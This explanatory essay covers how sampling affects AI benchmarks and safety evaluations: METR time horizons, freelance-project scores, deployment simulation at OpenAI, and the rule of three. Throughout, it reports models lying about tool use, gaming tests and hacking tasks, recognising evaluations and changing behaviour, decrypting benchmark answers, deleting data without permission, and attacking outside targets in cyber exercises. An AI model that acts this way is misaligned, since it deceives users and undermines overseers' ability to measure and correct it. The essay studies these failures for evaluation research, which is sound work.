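Automatic scoring tends to push scores up. A program can check whether code passes tests, but not whether a colleague would accept it. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes an experiment on real software tasks in which agents' code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review. Automatic scoring also limits which tasks are tested. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) calls this a selection bias towards clear-cut tasks and away from messier real work.

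The way developers train models makes that bias a bigger problem. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. As *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) points out, this method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. The tasks easiest to put in a benchmark are therefore also the easiest to train on. In Meng's identity, this is a positive correlation between a task being in the sample and the model being able to do it.

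Short tasks usually raise scores as well, because agents fail more often as tasks get longer. In OpenAI's October results, the score was 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Test designers prefer short tasks because comparing agents with humans means paying an expert for every hour of work.

Most benchmark tasks also give the agent everything it needs in the instructions. Real work often depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with a large body of code, and an agent that lacks these will do worse than its test score suggests. Publishing a benchmark probably raises scores too, because developers can tune their systems to similar tasks and the answers may leak into training data.

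Designers who want a hard test often remove the questions that existing models can answer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives two examples: HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Suppose an old model answers 700 of 1,000 candidate questions, and a new model answers 650 of the same questions plus 100 of the other 300. On the full set, the new model scores 75% and the old model 70%. If the designers keep only the 300 questions that the old model missed, the new model scores 33% and the old model 0%. Filtering makes both models look worse and the progress between them look much greater.

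### METR's time horizon

A percentage score alone gives little information about how hard the tasks were. To address this, METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. This horizon does not measure how long the model can work unattended, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

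The method appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, though for some tasks it has to rely on estimates. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

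Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average β on the original suite is roughly 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon would have a 35% chance of completing a four-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a task of about 24 minutes.

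METR draws its tasks from two existing collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and a set of shorter tasks of its own. Nearly all concern software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR designs them to be self-contained, with success criteria a computer can check. It acknowledges that this makes them much "cleaner" than real economically valuable labour. METR defines a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer with little background could finish in two hours; someone who already knew the project might need much less. METR also expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

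When METR applied the time-horizon measure to other domains, it found similar exponential growth but different absolute horizons. The main analysis excluded benchmarks where the time humans need for a task poorly predicts whether models succeed at it. This was reasonable, since a horizon means little on those benchmarks, but it limits the finding to areas where longer tasks are clearly harder for AI.

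Even in METR's suite, tasks that take humans longer are not always much harder for AI systems. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

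METR's first suite, in March 2025, had 170 tasks. In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger suite and used it to re-estimate the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, and the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days. This is good evidence that the trend did not depend on a few unusual tasks. But the new suite had similar kinds of tasks to the old one, and METR had dropped some weaker models that it thought unlikely to affect the trend.

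By then the best models were solving most of the tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the suite had few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed their human completion times instead of measuring them. METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Small decisions in the analysis also began to matter more. METR (2026) found in March that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected older models' horizons less. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current suite.

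In November METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with far longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Some tasks required judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR still found exponential progress on some capabilities, so how capable models appear overall depends heavily on whether a suite includes tasks that require judgement or only tasks that a computer can check.

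Naam compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI, which gives a rough idea of how far clean tasks could mislead. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. However, Naam estimated the horizons from a composite index of benchmark scores, not from METR's direct measurements, and some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible. Impossible tasks have a large effect at high reliability. If they made up 15% of the total, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a β of 0.6, that alone would make its 80% horizon about five times shorter. A factor of five is much less than 33, and the messiness of real work could plausibly explain much of the remaining gap.

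### Paid freelance projects

One alternative is to draw tasks from work that someone has already paid for. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects. The score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's result to be at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's software tasks. Both results were informative about the kind of work they covered, but an observer could have concluded from METR's chart that agents were already doing substantial professional work, and from the freelance projects that they could do almost none.

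In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A project counts only if the whole result is good enough, so an agent that used to fall slightly short on many projects could raise its score a lot by improving a little. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year therefore doesn't mean that agents became more than sixteen times as capable. In *General capability* (2026), Gregory Lewis argues more generally that a small increase in a benchmark score may reflect a large increase in ability, or the reverse.

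Freelance projects are closer to real work than most benchmark tasks, but they are not a representative sample of it. A client has to be able to describe the job in writing, give it to a stranger and judge the finished product. That rules out much office work, such as managing a team, looking after a system for years or deciding which project to commission. The comparison also requires a professional's finished work, which excludes projects that the freelancer abandoned. These restrictions probably make the projects easier for an AI agent than remote work as a whole. But freelancers do a lot of design, video and other visual work. If agents are worse at that than at writing text or code, the index could understate their ability in an office where most of the work is text. Because the result is a share of projects, a small logo also counts as much as a month of architectural drawings, and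 weighting by price or hours could change the result considerably.

### When 1,000 items count as 270

Test items often come in groups. A designer may write ten questions about the same passage, or ten versions of one programming problem with different numbers. A model that understands the passage will tend to get most of the questions about it right, so the tenth answer adds less information than the first. This need not bias the score, but it makes the usual margin of error too small.

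Suppose a test has n items in groups of m, and the correlation between results in the same group is r. If r is 0, items in a group are no more alike than any others, and if r is 1, the model gets all of them right or all of them wrong. Let σ² be the variance of a single result. The total for a group has variance mσ² from its items separately, plus m(m − 1)rσ² from the correlations between pairs. Together these make 1 + (m − 1)r times the variance that independent items would have. The effective sample size, the number of independent items that would give the same precision, is therefore

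n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If a test has 10 questions about each of 100 passages, and results on questions about the same passage have a correlation of 0.3, its effective sample size is 1,000/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 270. For a model that scores 50%, the standard error is 3.0 percentage points instead of the 1.6 that a tester would calculate by treating the questions as independent. Writing more questions about the same passages hardly helps. With 100 questions per passage, the test would have 10,000 questions but an effective sample size of only 326. One question about each of 1,000 passages would give an effective sample size of 1,000.

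Repeated runs of one task form a group in the same way. METR reports that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds about half the time on each mixed task, the correlation between runs of the same task is about two thirds. Six runs of one task then give about as much information as 1.4 independent runs, so six runs on each of 30 tasks, 180 in total, give about as much as single runs on 42 different tasks.

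### When a ranking is enough

The exact mix of tasks often matters little for ranking models, because better models tend to do better on almost any test. If one model beats another at every kind of task, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. Models several generations apart usually differ in this way, so a crude benchmark can show which is stronger.

The ranking is less secure when two models have different strengths. Suppose we compare the agents that succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks with a rival that succeeds at 60% and 50%. If monitoring tasks make up 80% of the suite, the agents win by 68% to 58%. If they make up 20%, the rival wins by 52% to 36%. The ranking changes when monitoring makes up about 57% of the suite.

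Models can also rank differently on individual questions than they do overall. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, gave six benchmarks to six sizes of Qwen3, a family of language models, and collected 20 responses to each question from each model. Models that were weaker overall did better than stronger ones, by more than chance would readily explain, on 8% of the questions in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and on 56% in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Some of the questions they inspected had faults in their content or scoring, so not every reversal reflects a real difference in ability. Even so, a ranking based on a small selection of GPQA questions could depend a good deal on which ones the tester picked.

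Trends often stay the same when the tasks change, for a similar reason to rankings. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how errors in the human completion times would affect METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the ratios between models' horizons stay the same, and so does the doubling time. Giving the harder tasks to stronger professionals could still distort the trend, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check whether METR had done this.

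A reliable ranking or trend may be enough for someone choosing between two products or asking whether progress has slowed, but a safety decision often depends on an absolute level. Suppose a company has promised stricter security once its model can complete tasks that take an expert 24 hours, and it measures a horizon of 16 hours. If that measurement could be off by a factor of 2.3, the true figure could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. The company may know that the new model is better than the last one without knowing whether the new model has passed the 24-hour limit.

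## Which inputs are tested: test prompts and real use

Even within a single task, a model's response may depend on the exact input. A request for help with a burglary might arrive as one blunt sentence, as the fortieth message in a story about thieves, or inside a file that an agent opens while working. Most safety tests use inputs that someone wrote or picked for the test, but their conclusions are usually about the inputs that users will send.

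Hand-written prompts cover the dangers their writers thought of. Synthetic prompts come from a language model that writes requests or plays the user, so a tester can easily produce thousands of variations on a few ideas. People or programs create adversarial prompts by repeatedly changing the wording until a model complies. Developers can also select real conversations in which an earlier model behaved badly, as OpenAI does for a set it calls Challenging Prompts. The error rates on that set do not represent average traffic, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model.

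Choosing prompts because an old model failed on them also makes new models look better than they are, just as removing the questions that old models can answer exaggerates progress on a benchmark. One test of GPT-6 Astra may have this bias. It used attacks from programs instructed to get past earlier GPT models, and OpenAI notes that those models should be expected to score lower. Half the attacks came from a program that was not used in Astra's training, so Astra had not simply been trained on them, but the older models were still at a disadvantage.

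### The distance between benchmarks and ordinary use

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two well-known sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. Kaur used two measures of similarity, one based on shared distinctive words and the other on a neural network that gives texts with similar meanings similar coordinates. On both measures, benchmark prompts scored more than three times as high against one another (0.18 and 0.19) as against the users' queries (0.057 and 0.055).

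This ratio is weaker evidence than it seems. The benchmark prompts resemble one another because they all ask for something harmful, while a request for a recipe and a request to fix a spreadsheet may have as little in common as either has with a benchmark prompt. Kaur's comparison of the collections as wholes is more informative. AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the ordinary queries (0.014 to 0.020), so good results on both would be little evidence of good results on the ordinary queries.

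Kaur adds that ordinary traffic differs from attack traffic, so a benchmark could be unlike everyday chats but close to what real attackers send, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

A model may behave identically on two very different prompts, so test prompts can differ in wording from real ones without biasing the results. But someone has to show that the model does behave the same way on both. Kaur points out that a perfect benchmark score by itself puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in real use, since all the harm could occur on kinds of input that the benchmark lacks.

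### Replaying real conversations

A developer with records of real use can draw its test inputs from them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a way of doing this at OpenAI. The method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. The team draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the model already in use, and keeps each conversation up to that message.
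2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The team fixes its scoring instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and counts how often it occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, the team scores the new model's real conversations in the same way and compares the results with the forecasts.

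For example, if 40 of 200,000 simulated replies insult the user, the forecast is 20 insults per 100,000 replies. The team samples messages rather than whole conversations, so a long chat is more likely to be sampled than a short one. This method is right for estimating a rate per reply, but not for estimating how many users ever receive an insult.

Everything before the new reply comes from a conversation with the older model, so the simulation can miss problems that build up between a user and the new model over many messages. However, Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement. The simulation also cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages.

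Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used a language model to score 20 categories of behaviour, including hateful content, help with crimes and lying about the use of tools. Their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before they first looked at the outcomes.

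### How good the forecasts were

Across the three launches, the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be about 7 or 15 per 100,000.

A developer deciding on a release may mainly want to know whether a problem will get better or worse. For disallowed content, Williams and colleagues found 13 cases in which a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in 7. This is a good result, but the sample is small, and only four of the 13 cases came from the blind GPT-5.4 forecasts. The simulation got all four right. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where those prompts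 had produced no failures from any model and so could not indicate a direction. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and a test for an advantage gave a p-value of 0.66, far above the usual 0.05 cut-off. An earlier version of the analysis gave 0.20, but it contained a copying error that made the no-change assumption look worse than it was.

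The table shows six of the categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts it has reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
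| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast a tripling of lies about tools, which nobody could have predicted from the old rate. It failed badly on calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast implied a fall of more than four fifths from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate more than tripled. Chance cannot explain the error, because the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 replies corresponds to about three cases in 200,000, and the true rate would have produced about 70.

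Williams and colleagues note that the simulation did better in the categories that mattered most, those whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It beat the no-change assumption in eight of these 11 categories, compared with three of the other nine. But this comparison favours the simulation, because the no-change assumption is bound to do badly in categories picked for having changed. Nobody knows before release which categories will change that much.

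Some of the errors look correctable. When the team ran the simulation with GPT-5.2, it gave a harassment rate of 37.6, well below the 56.0 observed in real use, so the simulation seems to understate harassment whichever model it runs. It also predicted that the rate would fall by about 3% from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Applying that change to the observed 56.0 gives a forecast of about 54, much closer to GPT-5.4's true rate of 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5.

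### Errors from the environment and from the prompts

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because the old prompts differ from those users send to the new model. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and prompts matched real use, so any systematic difference from the observed rate came from the environment. They also compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies to its own users' prompts with its simulated replies to prompts from GPT-5.2's users. Only the prompts changed, so they caused the difference.

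The errors from the environment and the old prompts multiply. If the environment makes a behaviour appear at a quarter of its true rate and the old prompts double the apparent rate, the forecast is half the true rate. Large errors in opposite directions can therefore cancel and produce an accurate forecast.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The main fault, the team suspects, was running the model through software that differed from ChatGPT's, a problem the team has since corrected. This is encouraging because engineers can copy the real software, even though they have no way to obtain future prompts.

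The effect of the prompts may not stay small. These were successive models in the same product, and only about six weeks separated the last GPT-5.2 conversations in the sample from the first GPT-5.4 ones. A new tool or a much more capable model could change what people ask for. Rates already seem somewhat unstable, since a category's rate typically varied more during one model's period of use than between successive models. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of that variation.

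### What the sampling frame left out

The 1.3 million conversations did not cover everything people do with OpenAI's models. The frame left out:

- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies;
- the API, through which other businesses build products on the models;
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent;
- temporary chats and conversations with file attachments;
- OpenAI's own employees;
- users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving its models.

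People with something sensitive to discuss may be more likely to open a temporary chat or refuse to let their data be used. If so, the sampling frame contains too few of those conversations, and a larger sample from it would not fix this. Checking the forecasts against real use would not reveal the problem, because Williams and colleagues measured the real rates in the same restricted frame. A forecast that is accurate for ordinary ChatGPT conversations could also be badly wrong for a company that uses the API to run a medical helpline.

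The check also cannot detect consistent scoring mistakes. If the scoring model misses a certain kind of deception, it will miss it both before and after release, so the forecast will still look accurate.

Codex needs a different kind of simulation because an agent's next step depends on files, websites and other programs. Running an unreleased model on the real ones could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For a separate study of about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI's employees, Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past responses and read-only access to some network services. A judge model then compared real and simulated runs and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator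 lacked the extra information and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, which is about what guessing would give.

OpenAI used this method before releasing GPT-6 Astra. On 54,218 internal Codex tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better on the kind of work OpenAI's staff delegate. OpenAI warns against treating the result as a direct measure of safety for outside users, whose work is different.

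### Old public chats as a substitute

Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's creators had offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. These users were an unusual group, and their requests were two or three years old.

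Forecasts from the substitute data, 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of three models, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider can use WildChat to get a rough idea of which problems are common, but it is weak support for choosing between two similar models.

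An average over all categories also hides where the method fails. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, singled out six categories that they thought most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others, though this figure isn't directly comparable with the average of 2.44 because it uses raw rates and includes two more models. The errors were larger probably because WildChat contains little agentic work. About two thirds of the conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

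Even so, prompts from WildChat elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1, the first model to show it, at about the rate seen in real use. Old conversations can therefore reveal a new fault if they contain the kind of question that triggers it. Sheahan and Carroll also found that tests on WildChat ranked models from several companies in nearly the same order as a synthetic audit did.

Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because companies usually hide a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. A scorer sometimes needs that text to tell a lie from a mistake. When Williams and colleagues withheld it from the scorer, the average error for deception and similar misbehaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the increase could be due to chance.

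### When test inputs look like tests

Real conversations also have the advantage of lacking features that are common in invented test prompts, such as exam-style wording, an unusually neat moral dilemma or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. A model may recognise these features, which testers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. This is a sampling problem because every test prompt may have such features, while almost no inputs in the target population do.

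Williams and colleagues measured awareness by showing complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asking it whether each was a test or real use. They also searched the chain of thought for statements that the model was undergoing an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends) and for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model. The table gives the share of conversations that met each description.

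| Source of the conversation | Detector called it a test | Model said it was in an alignment test | Model reasoned about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
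| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The detector identified between 98.9% and 100% of the items in each traditional test as test items, including in two tests not shown. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were mostly trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it doesn't take for tests and in none of those it does, and that it is as good at spotting tests as the detector. In real use it would misbehave in about 0.95% of conversations, and the simulation would give nearly the same figure. A traditional test that the model recognised 99.5% of the time would give 0.005%, which is almost 200 times too low. Adding more prompts with the same telltale features would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias.

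The detector results alone do not show that this happens. The detector was answering a direct question, whereas a model doing a task may never consider whether it is in a test. On AIME, for example, the detector recognised nearly every problem, but GPT-5.2 seldom reasoned about grading while solving them. Results also varied widely among the scheming tests. Nearly all the explicit statements behind the 26.8% came from one test, about sabotaging safety research, which supplied more than half of the sample. In eight of the 15 scheming tests, the model made no such statement.

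Replaying real conversations does not always hide the test so well. In OpenAI's simulation of Codex work, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work by a mixture of models. Because Astra and Sol received the same tasks, the gap suggests that Astra is more inclined to suspect a test. Flaws in the simulated tools may also have revealed the test. The judge mistook Astra's simulated runs for real ones 42.6% of the time, somewhat less often than if it had guessed. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, but a model may have suspected a test without mentioning it.

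Real use can also look like a test to a model. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter suggested that models in both real and simulated use suspect they are being tested when they encounter tool errors or other surprises, such as a file that has changed since they last read it.

Models' awareness of being tested rose quickly in 2026. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly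 the American level within a few months.

Anthropic did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on invented scenarios that tempted the model to commit blackmail or murder. It explained that the model had often said it was in a test, and that because the suite consisted of variations on three scenarios, it expected the model to be aware of this even when the model did not say so (quoted in Willison 2025).

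### Recognising a test and acting on it

A high rate of test awareness shows that a test may be misleading, but not by how much or in which direction. OpenAI's report on Astra separates metagaming from "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on its reasoning about the test in a way that undermines the result. A monitor identifies oversight gaming by reading the chain of thought, but a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its behaviour.

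To look beyond the reasons a model states, Anthropic scores transcripts from 1 to 10 using tools that read the model's internal activity. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appears to have influenced a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, but objects that Anthropic gives little indication of what the influence was. A model that suspects it is being tested might become more careful, or it might take risks because it thinks nothing is at stake.

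The best way to measure the effect is to change only what a model believes about a task. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, did this with long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved success rates in opposite directions.

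Hsu and Arnesen also found that all six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. For example, an agent that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in real work. The comparison depends on how closely the tests matched the real situations, but it gives reason not to assume that models always behave better when they recognise a test.

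Other models can respond in the opposite way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment, which peralice calls very tentative, on a task that tempts models to cheat. When peralice added a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring how agents behave, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This conflicts less with Hsu and Arnesen's result than it seems to, because the added line hinted at the test's purpose as well as revealing that it was a test. The experiment used a single artificial task, however, so it gives little indication of how large the effect is elsewhere.

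Researchers can also suppress the internal signals that accompany a model's awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that when these signals were suppressed, the model cooperated more with people who tried to misuse it, but its deception and power-seeking changed little. Tests of misuse may therefore have made that model look safer than it was, although interfering with a model's internals can have side effects unrelated to awareness.

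A model's recognition that it is being tested can distort capability tests as well. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. An explicit ban reduced this to 2 of 500. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence of danger in real use. But in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their real surroundings as simulated before they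 exceeded their instructions. A model that acts recklessly when it believes it is being tested can therefore do real damage if it mistakes real use for a test.

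## Rare failures and what a clean result shows

Testers may miss rare failures even when they draw their prompts from real use and the model never notices the test. Suppose a model gives serious help with a weapon once in every 200,000 conversations. A random sample of 1,000 conversations will contain no such case 99.5% of the time. The failure rates that a clean result can rule out depend mainly on the number of trials.

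### The rule of three

If a model fails at a rate p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean result, we set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a test of n independent cases produces no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the rate were higher than this bound, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded from 2.996. For 99% confidence, it becomes 4.6.

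AdvBench, the set of harmful requests that Kaur compared with real chats, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses them all, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.57%, which would mean about 5,700 failures a day at a million daily uses. A run of 100,000 prompts without a failure lowers the limit to 0.003%, which still allows 30 failures a day. To rule out an average of more than one failure a day, the tester would need about three million trials without a failure.

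These figures are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. In drug safety, too, such a limit can be mistaken for the actual rate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators expect companies to apply it when a suspected side effect never occurred in their trials. If doctors report the side effect only after the drug is on sale, the company may have to list its frequency as 3/n, which can make the side effect look more common than it is.

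*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm as well as how many patients it followed. In an AI test, that thoroughness depends on the scorer. If the scorer catches only 60% of harmful replies, the upper limit on their rate rises from 3/n to 3/(0.6n), or 5/n, so 520 clean results are consistent with a rate of almost 1%.

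### How far a clean result should change a belief

The rule of three gives a limit, but someone deciding on a release may also want to know how strongly a clean result favours one hypothesis over another. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a clean result if the model is dangerous divided by the chance of a clean result if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the prior odds that the model is dangerous by this ratio gives the updated odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety.

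Kaur compares a worrying failure rate with half that rate, because a 50% reduction is the improvement safety reports claim most often. The table shows this comparison for a clean run of 520 prompts. Its last column gives the number of clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold.

| Rates compared | Chance of a clean run at the higher rate | Chance at the lower rate | Likelihood ratio | Prompts for a tenfold change |
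|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 0.97 | 46,049 |

If someone starts out thinking the two rates are equally likely, a clean run should lower their probability for the 1% rate from 50% to about 7%. In the second row, the probability of the higher rate falls only to 44%. The same 520 prompts therefore provide strong evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

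Comparing a failure rate of 0.1% with half that rate makes the test look somewhat weaker than it is, because the two rates are so close together. But comparing 0.1% with zero would improve the ratio only to 0.59. The test is weak mainly because a model with a failure rate of 0.1% will usually get through 520 prompts without failing.

When failures are common, even one harmful reply in 520 can be evidence of a lower failure rate. We would expect about five harmful replies at a rate of 1% and two or three at 0.5%, so a single one fits the lower rate better. But if we compare a rate below about one in 380 with half that rate, a single harmful reply favours the higher one. These comparisons address only how often the model fails, since one harmful reply already shows that it can.

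The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur describes a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts from even odds. The regulator should then require a ratio of 0.01 or lower, which takes 915 clean prompts when the worrying rate is 1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. For some categories of harm, the required number of prompts will exceed any realistic budget. Kaur recommends that developers in that position say so and rely on other kinds of evidence.

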